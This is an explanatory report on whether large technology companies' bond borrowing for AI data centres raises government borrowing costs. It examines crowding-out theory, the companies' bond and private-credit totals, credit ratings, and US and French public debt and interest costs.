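# Whether AI companies' borrowing crowds out indebted governments

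## The commentary and the bond-market ideas behind it

The economist Paola Subacchi warned on 18 November 2026 that technology companies' borrowing to build AI data centres could make it more expensive for governments to borrow. Her commentary, *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom*, appeared in the Singapore newspaper The Business Times, which wrote in its summary under the headline that the companies "could be outbidding the world's poorest countries for the same capital pool". Economists call this effect crowding out. One borrower's demand for funds raises interest rates or takes up the available buyers of debt, so others borrow less or pay more.

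Other writers had already applied the idea to AI that autumn. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Is AI crowding out other investment?*, from September, was about companies outside the AI business that need money for factories and equipment. Subacchi is concerned with governments, especially those of developing countries.

### Subacchi's argument

Her reasoning goes like this:

1. AI companies now rely on debt. The hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large cloud and AI data centres, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, used to pay for their investment mainly out of cash flow and equity. Their plans have outgrown both.
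2. Their long bonds suit pension funds and insurers, which owe money decades ahead and want safe assets that pay out over a similar period.
3. Governments need the same buyers for their own long bonds.
4. Yields on government bonds could therefore rise, and with them the cost of public borrowing.
5. Developing countries could then face a "double squeeze". Capital from abroad becomes scarcer and more expensive, and borrowing at home becomes more expensive along with it, at the expense of local investment.

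Subacchi hedges the last two steps. She calls crowding out a risk, writes that yields "could" go up and that developing countries "may" face the squeeze, and says she cannot rule out a debt crisis. She is firmer about the competition for pension and insurance money, which she treats as already happening. In her account, AI borrowing adds to a strain that would exist without it, because public debt was already high in the United States and France and central banks had gone back to raising interest rates.

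Few dispute that AI companies have to borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, concluded that investment on the expected scale would force them to move from operating cash flow to debt, with private credit (loans from investment funds and similar lenders, outside the public bond market) playing a fast-growing part. If anything, Subacchi understates the spending. She cites an estimate of $1 trillion or more for the hyperscalers' capital spending up to 2028, while Quartz reports a projection of $700 billion to $800 billion for 2026 alone.

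The bonds also appeal to pension funds and insurers. An insurer that has sold annuities owes retirees an income for decades, and a thirty-year bond pays interest over much the same period. Quartz attributes the purchases to this matching of income with obligations, not to speculation on AI. Slok (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank's forum, likewise describes European insurers and pension funds as natural buyers of long corporate bonds. Whether their purchases cost governments anything depends on how bond markets set prices.

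### Yields, spreads and ratings

*What Are Corporate Bonds?*, an introductory guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares a bond to an IOU. The buyer lends money, and the issuer is legally obliged to pay interest and repay the loan on an agreed date. The buyer can sell the bond before then at the market price. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns at that price. It is also the issuer's cost of new borrowing, because nobody will buy a new bond that pays less than an equivalent old one.

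A bond's price and yield move in opposite directions. In an example from another SEC bulletin, an investor pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond with 3 percent interest, and a year later market rates have risen to 4 percent. The bond still pays $30 a year, while a new one pays $40, so its price drops to $925. The next buyer gets a yield of 4 percent from the $30 a year and the $75 gain when the issuer repays the full $1,000.

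The drop is bigger for longer bonds, because the owner is stuck with the low interest for more years. With 29 years left instead of nine, the same bond would fall to about $829. This sensitivity to interest rates is called duration, and it is why the length of the AI companies' bonds matters as well as the amount. A billion dollars of thirty-year bonds carries more than twice the interest-rate risk of a billion dollars of ten-year bonds. Slok argues that hyperscalers, along with governments and other companies, are adding duration to a market whose investors already hold a lot of it, and that the total puts upward pressure on the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones.

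Investors price most dollar bonds by starting from the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar length, which is very safe. That yield is the benchmark yield, and the extra that a riskier borrower pays is the spread. If a developing country can borrow for ten years at 8 percent when the ten-year Treasury yields 5 percent, its spread is 3 percentage points, or 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A 5 percent Treasury yield is realistic for late 2026. In September, Labia (2026) was already asking in *When do bond yields become too high?* what a decisive move above that level would do to AI projects and to markets.

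The country's yield could rise from 8 to 9 percent because the Treasury yield rises from 5 to 6 percent, or because the spread widens from 3 to 4 points. In either case, the finance ministry pays an extra $10 million a year on every $1 billion of new bonds. Fixed-rate bonds that it sold earlier cost no more than before, so the extra expense builds up only as those fall due and the government replaces them. A higher Treasury yield also raises the benchmark for the US government, Meta and everyone else who borrows in dollars, while a wider spread affects this country and others that investors put in the same class.

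You can't tell from a rise in yields alone which of these has happened. In October, Bank of America strategists made an argument about developing countries much like Subacchi's. The average yield on emerging economies' dollar bonds had by then risen by nearly one percentage point since the middle of the year, according to Sina Finance's *AI巨头发债虹吸全球资本 新兴市场债券发行面临挤出效应* (2026). That is about the size of the move from 8 to 9 percent, and it could be all benchmark, all spread or a mixture.

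The spread depends largely on how likely investors think the borrower is to default. Rating agencies grade that risk from AAA downwards, and a rating of BBB- or higher counts as investment grade, which many pension funds and insurers require. Companies without such a rating have to offer more interest to attract buyers, as the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* explains, and so do countries. Most hyperscalers are well above that threshold. Subacchi puts most of them at AA- or better, while the business school IESE gives a slightly lower range of A to AA. At IESE's ratings, their bonds would be a less close substitute for Treasuries but still very safe. When Meta sold a thirty-year bond in October 2025, it paid 98 basis points over Treasuries, about a third of the spread in the example.

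Credit ratings complicate the idea of a single pool of capital. Most frontier economies, the smaller and riskier of the developing countries that sell bonds to international investors, are rated below investment grade. A pension fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds could not have bought a B-rated country's bonds instead of Meta's. AI borrowing would have to affect such a country indirectly, either through the benchmark yield or through the funds that take more risk and do buy its bonds, if some of them come to prefer Meta's. "Outbidding" must mean that the companies offer a return that looks better for the risk, not a higher one, since 98 basis points is well below 300.

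AI companies' borrowing is also small relative to the world bond market. DevelopmentAid's account of the OECD's Global Debt Report for 2026 puts that market at $109 trillion and borrowing in 2026 at $29 trillion. Subacchi expects four of the AI companies to borrow about $250 billion. A small share can still matter in parts of the market with fewer buyers, such as very long bonds.

### Textbook crowding out and its reversal

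*AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) gives the standard account of crowding out, in which government borrowing reduces private investment. When an economy is at or near full employment, private borrowers are already using all the credit available at the current interest rate. A government with a deficit to finance has to offer a higher rate to attract funds, which makes some private projects unprofitable, so businesses drop them.

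The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the budget for the US Congress, estimates that each extra dollar of federal deficit reduces private investment by 33 cents, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a group concerned with the national debt. Investment falls by less than the full dollar because higher interest rates also encourage saving and attract money from abroad, which cover part of the government's borrowing needs. The American think tank Third Way adds a second channel, which it calls portfolio substitution, where investors who fill their portfolios with government bonds have less room for private assets.

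Crowding out requires an economy without much slack. Krugman recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, politicians invoked it to justify spending cuts when unemployment was high and there were plenty of idle savings. In those conditions a deficit can have the opposite effect ("crowding in"), because it strengthens the economy and gives firms a reason to invest. Krugman thinks the economy doesn't have much slack in 2026, with unemployment relatively low and inflation elevated.

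Subacchi's argument reverses the usual roles. Private companies do the heavy borrowing, and governments pay more or go without. Krugman partly agrees. He says a surge of private spending can raise interest rates just as a deficit does, and holds that the AI boom is the main cause of the rise in long-term rates, but in his article the boom crowds out housing, offices, factories and other private investment, not governments. Both textbook channels still apply when the roles are reversed. AI companies may bid up interest rates in general, or their bonds may replace government bonds in investors' portfolios.

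The Congressional Budget Office's 33 cents measures how government borrowing affects firms, and it does not apply in reverse because firms and governments respond to interest rates differently. A firm can drop a project that is no longer profitable, but a government still has salaries, pensions and maturing debts to meet, and a rich one will mostly keep borrowing at the higher rate. The AI companies are not very sensitive to interest rates either. Krugman points out that they spend much of their money on processors that lose their value within a few years, so borrowing costs matter less to them than to someone putting up a building. If neither the AI companies nor the big governments cut back, the borrowers who can be priced out or refused will have to, including poor countries, home builders and ordinary firms. This seems to be the best reason for taking Subacchi's worry seriously even though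 the AI companies' share of world borrowing is small.

Krugman notes that other American investment did not fall during the technology boom of the 1990s, mostly because large sums came in from abroad. A boom financed that way would spare American firms but leave less for borrowers elsewhere. He finds no sign of a similar surge of foreign money in the balance-of-payments data for the present boom. This is evidence against the idea that AI is drawing the world's savings into the United States, but it is not decisive, because a country's bonds can lose their buyers without any change in the total that flows across borders.

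The domestic half of the "double squeeze" is the usual form of crowding out, in which government borrowing displaces private borrowing. A government that can no longer afford to borrow abroad borrows from its own banks and savers instead, which raises interest rates at home and leaves local firms with less credit.

### Three different claims

People who say that AI borrowing crowds out indebted governments may mean that it raises yields for everyone, that it widens spreads for weak borrowers, or that it shuts some countries out of the bond market. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

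If yields rise for everyone, the benchmark has moved, and the country in the example pays 9 percent because the Treasury yields 6. Subacchi describes this when she writes about rising yields in sovereign-debt markets. A poor country may find the extra percentage point much harder to pay than a rich one does, but investors have not singled it out. The evidence would be a higher Treasury yield with roughly unchanged spreads. Even then, it would be hard to show that AI borrowing was responsible, because deficits, inflation and central banks also affect that yield.

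The claim that spreads widen concerns only weak borrowers, and the newspaper's word "outbidding" fits this claim best. On this account, investors who used to accept 3 points over Treasuries now ask the country for 4, because AI companies' bonds give them a decent return with less risk. Spreads also widen when a country's own finances get worse, so a fair test has to allow for that. They can also move in the opposite direction from Treasury yields. If the Treasury yield rises to 6 percent while the spread narrows to 2.5 points, the country pays 8.5 percent, half a point more than before, even though investors are charging it less for its risk.

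Loss of access, the most serious of the three, means that a country cannot sell bonds abroad at a rate it can afford, or cannot sell them at all. Subacchi warns of this in remarking that external capital may become scarcer as well as more expensive. Yields are a poor guide to loss of access because the average yield on new issues covers only the countries that could still borrow, so it may look steady even when the weakest have dropped out. A better guide is which governments sold bonds, for how many years, and how much they raised after subtracting repayments.

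## What the AI companies have borrowed

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest hyperscalers, sold about $20 billion of bonds in 2024, less than half what they sold in 2020. They sold $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Over the same period their share of new investment-grade bonds in the United States rose from 2 to 11 percent, according to figures from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Vanguard seems to have counted only bonds sold in the American market. Including foreign sales, private loans and the debts of firms that build data centres for the hyperscalers, the total for 2026 is three or four times as large.

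### Why cash flow stopped being enough

A company can pay for its own construction as long as its business brings in more cash than it spends on buildings and equipment. The difference is called free cash flow. The hyperscalers used to have plenty of it, and *Financing the AI boom* shows that they carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies. Their capital spending then rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, and analysts expect it to reach $777 billion in 2026.

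Alphabet's business generated nearly $40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the company spent almost $45 billion on data centres, servers and other equipment. Prior (2026) reported in *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* that this was the first time Alphabet's free cash flow had fallen below zero. In the third quarter Alphabet burned another $9 billion, and Meta reported its first cash burn in more than a decade. Azhar (2026) reported in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* that by late October only Microsoft in the group still expected to cover its spending. Microsoft borrowed anyway, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company wanted to preserve its cash flow and flexibility.

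The companies could sell shares instead. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin expressed doubts about this in January, because AI share prices are volatile and new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. Alphabet nevertheless raised $49.6 billion from shares in the first half of 2026, almost as much as the $51.8 billion it raised from bonds. In the same period a year earlier, it bought back $28.3 billion of its own shares.

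Debt has therefore added to the older sources of money rather than replacing them. Subacchi expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to sell $250 billion of bonds in 2026, which is only about a third of what analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend. Much of the rest still comes from their own businesses.

### Company bonds

The simplest form of AI debt is a bond that the hyperscaler itself sells. The debt is on the company's balance sheet, and the company has to repay it whether or not the data centres earn anything.

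Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, reported that ten of the 21 largest bond deals on record took place in 2026. Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds on 10 March and another €14.5 billion in Europe the same week. Alphabet followed in August with $25 billion in ten parts, the last due in 2066. Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*, reported that investors placed about $115 billion of orders, but that Alphabet had to pay higher yields than before and said it would now sell bonds in the US market twice a year.

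Both companies have also looked for buyers in other currencies. Amazon sold its first sterling bonds in September, raising £4.25 billion ($5.8 billion). The bonds mature in three to 19 years and yield 5.2 to 6.7 percent, according to Subacchi. Amazon raised far less than it did in March, so it was presumably trying to reach investors who would not have bought the dollar bonds.

Alphabet issued the longest bond, with a term of 100 years, earlier in 2026. It carries only slightly more of the interest-rate risk that worries Slok than a thirty-year bond of the same size would. If yields rose from 6 to 7 percent, a 100-year bond would lose about 14 percent of its value and a thirty-year bond about 12 percent. At a yield of 6 percent, $1,000 due in 100 years is worth about $3 today, so almost all of the 100-year bond's value comes from its interest payments. The large quantities of thirty- and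 forty-year bonds add far more to the total risk that investors have to absorb than a single 100-year bond does.

Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, its first bond sale in the United States for more than nine years. On 12 November Alphabet opened its first sales in Hong Kong dollars and Singapore dollars, with early orders worth about US$5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Those orders include some from the banks arranging the sale, and they measure demand rather than the amount borrowed. In August Alphabet's orders came to more than four times what it sold. Mark (2026), in *Apple, Google, and Microsoft issue massive bond sales to fund AI expansion*, counts the $7.5 billion Apple raised on 5 November as part of the same spree. But Apple's stated purpose was liquidity and repaying old debt, so the sum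 doesn't belong in a total of AI borrowing.

### Private credit and separate vehicles

Private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI companies by January 2026, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. This was nearly 8 percent of all their lending, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements think the amount could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They count a borrower as an AI company if its business is artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology. Most of the loans are small by hyperscaler standards, averaging $169 million, compared with $25 billion for Alphabet's August sale.

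Private credit loans also have different terms. The average loan runs for 4.7 years and costs 6.2 percentage points more than a short-term benchmark rate, about what the same funds charge borrowers in other industries. Microsoft paid less than one percentage point over Treasuries to borrow for thirty years. A five-year loan at private credit rates is no substitute for a long government bond, so private credit matters more to the claim that AI raises interest rates in general than to the claim that it draws buyers away from government bonds.

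The third form is harder to see. A hyperscaler can have a separate company, usually called a special-purpose vehicle, borrow the money and own the data centre, and then rent it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, uses Meta's Hyperion project as his example:

1. Meta began a data centre that will cost around $30 billion and sold 80 percent of its equity in the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
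2. Their joint venture, named Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. About 90 percent of the project is thus debt, far more than a company with Meta's rating would carry on its own books.
3. Meta will rent the whole site under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, and the rent will repay the lenders.
4. Meta may leave at the end of any lease. The site then goes up for sale, and if it fetches less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. This promise is a residual value guarantee.

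American accounting rules let Meta leave both the later rents and the guarantee off its balance sheet, although it is certain to owe one or the other. Meta pays extra for this arrangement. Beignet's debt yields 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, and the difference comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the extra cost is worth it to Meta because shareholders value the company like a software firm and might not if it looked like an infrastructure builder.

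Beignet's debt doesn't appear in a count of Meta's bonds, but it competes with government bonds much as Meta's own bonds do. Standard & Poor's rated it A+, so a pension fund that needs safe long-term assets can buy it instead of Treasuries.

Chipmakers have begun using the same arrangement. The Business Times' *US$70 billion in 'phantom liabilities'* (2026) describes deals in which a vehicle borrows to buy chips and repays the loan with payments from a customer's contract. If the customer stops paying, the vehicle leases the chips to someone else or sells them, and a guarantor covers any shortfall. Broadcom is the guarantor for chips that Anthropic uses, and in August Nvidia announced a $500 billion financing partnership in which it may offer similar support. The newspaper put such guarantees at roughly $70 billion before Nvidia's announcement.

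Van Nieuwerburgh also cites a much bigger number from the rating agency Moody's. The hyperscalers have promised about $970 billion in lease payments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets. Adding this to their bonds would be a mistake, because a lease is a promise to pay rent over many years, and where a vehicle has borrowed against that rent, counting both the lease and the vehicle's debt counts the same data centre twice.

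Morgan Stanley's projection for 2025 to 2028, which Van Nieuwerburgh also reports, was that about $800 billion would come from private credit, $150 billion from structured finance (debt secured on pools of assets or their income) and $200 billion from corporate debt. But Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $300 billion of bonds between the start of 2025 and the summer of 2026. More of the borrowing has therefore gone through the public bond market than the bank expected, and governments borrow in that market too.

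### Subacchi's three bond totals

Subacchi writes that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $194 billion from bonds in the first half of 2026. Prior gives the same sum for them, but for the year up to early August. Sina Finance reports that these four, Nvidia and SpaceX had together sold about $244 billion of bonds by 13 July. Atkins lists a $25 billion sale in 2026 by each of Nvidia and SpaceX, and subtracting those leaves about $194 billion. Subacchi's date is therefore at most two weeks too early, unless Nvidia or SpaceX had sold other bonds by 13 July.

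Her figure of $108 billion for 2025 also fits the other counts. Atkins counts $93.3 billion in the American market alone, which leaves about $15 billion for sales elsewhere. *With Pressures Rising in Global Debt Markets*, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives $122 billion for nine hyperscalers.

Subacchi's forecast of $250 billion for the whole of 2026 looks too low. Alphabet's August sale and Amazon's sterling bonds bring the $194 billion to about $225 billion by the end of September, leaving out any smaller sales in other currencies. Amazon and Alphabet together reportedly sold about $70 billion between July and mid-October, which would bring the $194 billion to $264 billion, although anything Amazon sold in early July may be counted twice. InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026) cites Bloomberg data showing that the leading American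 technology companies have sold $387 billion of bonds since the start of 2025. Subtracting Subacchi's $108 billion for 2025 leaves $279 billion for 2026, if Bloomberg means the same companies. The four had probably passed her forecast, or come very close to it, before she published it on 18 November. Microsoft's $25 billion would be on top of the four companies' total.

### Why the other totals are so far apart

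Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from under $200 billion to over $500 billion, mostly because they include different borrowers. Morgan Stanley expected all AI-related debt issued worldwide to exceed $500 billion that year (The Business Times, *Global AI debt issuance to top US$500 billion in 2026*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion by 22 July (中财网, *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元*, 2026). AFP reported that the technology sector had borrowed about $500 billion in nine months (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*). The Chinese financial site JRJ reported nearly $368 billion of bonds from hyperscalers and data-centre developers by late October (*AI融资热潮席卷全球债市*, 2026).

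| Estimate | Borrowers and debt included | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | Bonds of five hyperscalers, apparently in the US market only | To 31 July 2026 | $132 billion |
| Atkins | Bonds of the same five in the US market | To 30 October 2026 | $182 billion |
| Subacchi | Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in all currencies | First half of 2026 | $194 billion |
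| Sina Finance, July | Bonds of those four, Nvidia and SpaceX | To 13 July 2026 | $244 billion |
| Bloomberg, in InternetUA | Bonds of cloud giants and data-centre developers | To late October 2026 | Over $313 billion |
| JRJ | Bonds of hyperscalers and data-centre developers | To late October 2026 | Nearly $368 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, in 中财网 | All AI-related debt | To 22 July 2026 | $489 billion |
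| AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News | Technology companies' borrowing | January to September 2026 | About $500 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, in The Business Times | All AI-related debt worldwide | Forecast for 2026 | Over $500 billion |
| International Monetary Fund | AI companies' share of global investment-grade bonds | Since 2024 | From below 1 percent to 10 percent |

Several of these figures agree once differences in their definitions are taken into account. Adding Alphabet's August bond sale and Microsoft's October sale, $25 billion each, to Vanguard's $132 billion gives Atkins's $182 billion. Vanguard's figure is $62 billion below Subacchi's at almost the same date, and bonds sold in Europe and other foreign markets could account for the gap. Goldman attributes about 40 percent of its $489 billion to the hyperscalers' own bonds, or about $196 billion, which is close to Subacchi's figure. The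 rest is debt owed by developers, financing vehicles and smaller firms.

The reports with the October totals of $313 billion and $368 billion both put world bond sales at $6.61 trillion, so the totals probably rest on the same data, but neither report explains the $55 billion difference. AFP's early October figure of $500 billion is barely above Goldman's July total, despite the large sales in between, so it was either compiled earlier than October or covers less of the borrowing.

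The report from JRJ also ranks Amazon as the fourth-largest bond issuer in the world in 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy but ahead of France and Britain. This ranking can't be true of all government borrowing, because the OECD expected its member governments alone to issue $18 trillion of bonds in 2026, nearly three times the $6.61 trillion in the report. The report's data must leave out most of the regular auctions at which governments sell their debt, so its statement that AI companies added twice as much new borrowing as governments did can't be true of all government borrowing either.

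Every sum in the table is gross issuance. This overstates how much new money governments raise from investors, because much of what they sell replaces maturing bonds. The hyperscalers had few bonds to replace. Microsoft, for instance, has just sold $25 billion of bonds and has a $4 billion issue from 2017 falling due in February. Gross figures therefore understate how much the AI companies add to the supply of bonds relative to governments.

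### What they plan to spend

Subacchi cites capital spending of $1 trillion or more up to 2028, which she equates with 3 percent of American GDP. That is far too low for a total over several years. The analysts' forecasts that Vanguard collected are $777 billion for 2026, $1.08 trillion for 2027 and $1.19 trillion for 2028, or about $3 trillion over the three years. The comparison with one year's GDP suggests that her source meant spending in a single year, which would be close to these forecasts.

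The OECD projects that nine hyperscalers will spend $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Their plans have since grown, and Vanguard's forecasts for only five of them total $5.4 trillion over the same years. The OECD calculates that if the nine companies financed half of the $4.1 trillion with bonds, they would sell about $410 billion a year, or 15 percent of the average amount that all nonfinancial companies have sold per year. Goldman Sachs expects the whole technology sector to borrow much more, $1.2 trillion in 2027 alone, according to AFP.

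Van Nieuwerburgh estimates spending from the cost of data centres rather than from the companies' budgets. A 200-megawatt AI data centre costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion to build, $0.4 billion to connect to power, and $5.6 billion for the chips and other equipment inside. The announced and planned projects in the United States could total 200 gigawatts by 2032, a thousand times that capacity, at a cost of $8.2 trillion. In his March draft, he put the cost at 2.8 percent of GDP a year. He raised the estimate to 3.6 percent a year through 2032 in the version he presented in September, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout*.

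Either figure would be above the American railway boom of 1865 to 1890, which by his estimate averaged 2.4 percent, and several times the telecom boom around 2000. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin called the AI boom unremarkable by historical standards, but it measured actual spending in mid-2025, about 1 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures are projections that assume developers will build everything they have announced. That would be four times the country's present capacity of 50 gigawatts, and he lists shortages of electricity and chips that could prevent it. If developers built half, the share of GDP would be half as large, and the need to borrow would also fall by roughly half.

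### How safe the borrowers are

Subacchi is correct that most hyperscalers, though not all, have ratings of AA- or higher. Microsoft has AAA from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's, a grade that only one other listed American company holds. Meta is at AA-, one notch above the A+ of its Beignet vehicle. Oracle's rating is far lower. *AI is running on borrowed money* (Sommer, 2026) reports that Standard & Poor's cut it on 9 July to BBB-, one notch above junk. By one account, Oracle's long-term debt had grown from $96 billion to $149 billion in a year, while AFP puts its debt at $125 billion.

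Investors have become more wary of the stronger companies as well. In October 2025 Meta paid 98 basis points over Treasuries to borrow for thirty years. A year later Microsoft paid almost as much, 95 basis points, even though it has the top credit rating, three notches above Meta's. In late October, insuring $10 million of Meta's debt against default cost $116,000 a year, or 116 basis points. Insurance on Oracle's debt cost around 275 basis points.

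Oracle matters more than its share of the borrowing suggests, because another downgrade would leave its bonds below investment grade. Funds that may hold only investment-grade debt could no longer buy them, and some current owners would have to sell. The bonds would then compete for the investors who also buy the debt of frontier economies.

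## What the United States and France owe, and what higher yields cost them

The US government added about $2.1 trillion to what it owes investors in the year to September 2026, roughly eight times what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle probably raised from bonds in 2026. Subacchi gives three figures to show that rich governments were already under strain: US federal debt of more than 100 percent of GDP; interest on that debt of $1 trillion a year, more than the country spends on defence; and French public debt of roughly 119 percent of GDP. All three are right, but the two debt ratios measure different things.

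### Checking the figures

Total US federal debt was $40.2 trillion when the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, according to the *Financial Audit* published on 9 November by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. About $8 trillion of this is money that one part of the government owes another. The largest internal lender is the Social Security pension trust fund, which held $2.3 trillion in March, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation.

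The other $32.3 trillion is debt held by the public. This is the part that matters for crowding out, because the Treasury has to find buyers for it. The "public" includes the Federal Reserve, which owned $4.2 trillion of federal debt a year earlier, according to the White House's *Analytical Perspectives* (2026).

The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts debt held by the public at 100 percent of GDP, a level the country has exceeded only in 1945 and 1946. The committee campaigns for smaller deficits, but its debt figure is consistent with official figures. Debt held by the public had grown to $32.6 trillion by the end of October, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Current Federal Debt and Deficit*. Subacchi's "exceeds 100 per cent" is true of total federal debt, which is about 124 percent of GDP, but borderline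 for debt held by the public.

The Treasury's accounts for fiscal 2026 show net interest of $1.05 trillion, 8 percent more than the year before, as reported by Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*. Other reports give different numbers:

- BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) has $1.36 trillion, which includes the interest that the Treasury credits to the government's own trust funds. The GAO's audit separates the two, with $1.4 trillion in all and about $1.1 trillion on debt held by the public.
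- Revell (2026), in *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge*, gives an increase of 11 percent instead of 8, citing the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The CBO's monthly reviews use a narrower measure, as it explained in its *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). They leave out interest that the government pays and receives on things other than Treasury securities, which probably accounts for the difference.

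Subacchi is right that interest costs more than defence, but it already did in fiscal 2025, when net interest was over $970 billion, according to the GAO's *Federal Debt Management* (2026). The committee estimates that interest was the second-largest item in the federal budget in 2026.

France's public debt was €3,595.5 billion at the end of June 2026, or 119.0 percent of GDP, according to *À la fin du deuxième trimestre 2026, le ratio de dette publique* (2026) by Insee, the national statistics office. The finance ministry expected the ratio to be 119.3 percent for 2026 and 121.7 percent for 2027, according to Xinhua's *France's public debt rises to 119 pct of GDP in Q2* (2026).

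### Putting both countries on one measure

These ratios cover different levels of government. The French figure includes the central government, the social security system and local authorities, while the American one includes only the federal government, although states and cities also sell bonds. The 19-point gap between them therefore doesn't show how much more France owes relative to GDP. The American total of 124 percent isn't comparable with France's 119 percent either, because it includes the $8 trillion the federal government owes itself. Under European rules, France's official measure excludes whatever one public body owes another, as Insee explains.

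A fair comparison therefore starts with American debt held by the public, adds the roughly $3.5 trillion (11 percent of GDP) that state and local governments owe, and subtracts the Treasury securities those governments own. As a rough estimate, the American ratio is then between 105 and 110 percent.

| Measure | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Federal debt held by the public, September 2026 | $32.3 trillion, 100% of GDP | No direct equivalent |
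| Total federal debt, September 2026 | $40.2 trillion, 124% of GDP | No direct equivalent |
| All levels of government, excluding what they owe each other | Roughly 105–110% of GDP | €3,595.5 billion, 119% of GDP (June 2026) |
| Latest full-year deficit | 6.2% of GDP (federal only, fiscal 2026) | 5.1% of GDP (all levels, 2025) |

France owes somewhat more than the United States relative to its economy on the European definition of debt, but less on the broader definition used by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). France also owns financial assets. Insee subtracts some of these from France's gross debt, which was 115.7 percent of GDP in 2025, to get a net debt of 108.5 percent.

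The two countries' debt ratios are too similar to explain on their own why investors worry more about one than the other. The United States borrows in its own currency, which central banks around the world hold as a reserve, while France shares its currency with other countries and cannot set its own interest rates.

### When higher yields reach the budget

Because higher yields affect only new and replaced debt, how fast they reach a budget depends on how soon the old debt falls due. About a third of American debt does so within 12 months, and another third has at least five years to run. These are the GAO's proportions for September 2025. Applying them to the $32.3 trillion of a year later shows what happens if all Treasury yields rise by 10 basis points and stay there:

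1. Over the first year, the Treasury replaces about $10.7 trillion of old debt, which adds $10.7 billion to its annual interest bill. It pays less than that in the first year itself, because it replaces some of the debt only towards the end.
2. It also borrows about $2.1 trillion more to cover the deficit. The extra 10 basis points on this new debt come to $2.1 billion a year.
3. After five years it has replaced 68 percent of the old debt, which costs an extra $22 billion a year. If it has gone on borrowing $2.1 trillion a year, the new debt adds over $10 billion.
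4. Once it has replaced all of the original $32.3 trillion, the extra cost on that debt alone is $32 billion a year.

The combined cost reaches $32 billion a year after about five years, when the government still pays the old rates on nearly a third of the old debt. This is about 3 percent of what the government now spends on net interest.

The example assumes that all yields rise together, but AI companies mostly sell long bonds, and Slok's argument about the term premium concerns long yields. Treasury bills, which mature within a year, make up about 22 percent of the debt, and their rates mostly follow the Federal Reserve's. If AI borrowing raises long yields but not bill rates, interest costs rise less and more slowly than in the example. Notes and bonds due within a year make up only 11 percent of the debt, so replacing them adds $3.6 billion to annual interest costs, and the eventual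 cost is $25 billion instead of $32 billion.

Interest on the public debt rose by $33 billion, or 7 percent, in the first six months of fiscal 2026. The CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for March 2026* (2026) attributed the rise to a larger debt and higher long-term rates, partly offset by lower short-term rates. The Federal Reserve's rate increase in September began to reduce that offset.

Much of the coming increase in American interest costs will happen even if yields stop rising. The average rate on the Treasury's marketable debt was 3.4 percent in September 2025, when a new ten-year note paid about 4.2 percent. Five-year notes that the Treasury sold in late 2021 for little more than 1 percent fell due in late 2026, and the interest on their replacements was several times as high. Even if AI companies stopped borrowing, the Treasury would keep replacing low-rate debt with higher-rate debt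 for years.

An extra 10 basis points on France's public debt of €3,595.5 billion would cost €3.6 billion a year once every public body has replaced its existing debt. The first-year cost is easiest to estimate from the bonds the state sells. Yaktu's *La dette publique française atteint 119 % du PIB* (2026) reports that the French debt agency planned to raise €310 billion in 2026 to cover the deficit and replace maturing debt. An extra 10 basis points on that sum would add €0.3 billion a year, about 9 percent of the eventual cost.

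The equivalent American share is about 18 percent, counting notes, bonds and new borrowing but not the replacement of bills. A rise in long yields therefore affects the American budget roughly twice as fast as the French one. The gap is probably a little smaller than this, because the French figure of €310 billion leaves out bonds sold by local authorities and the social security system.

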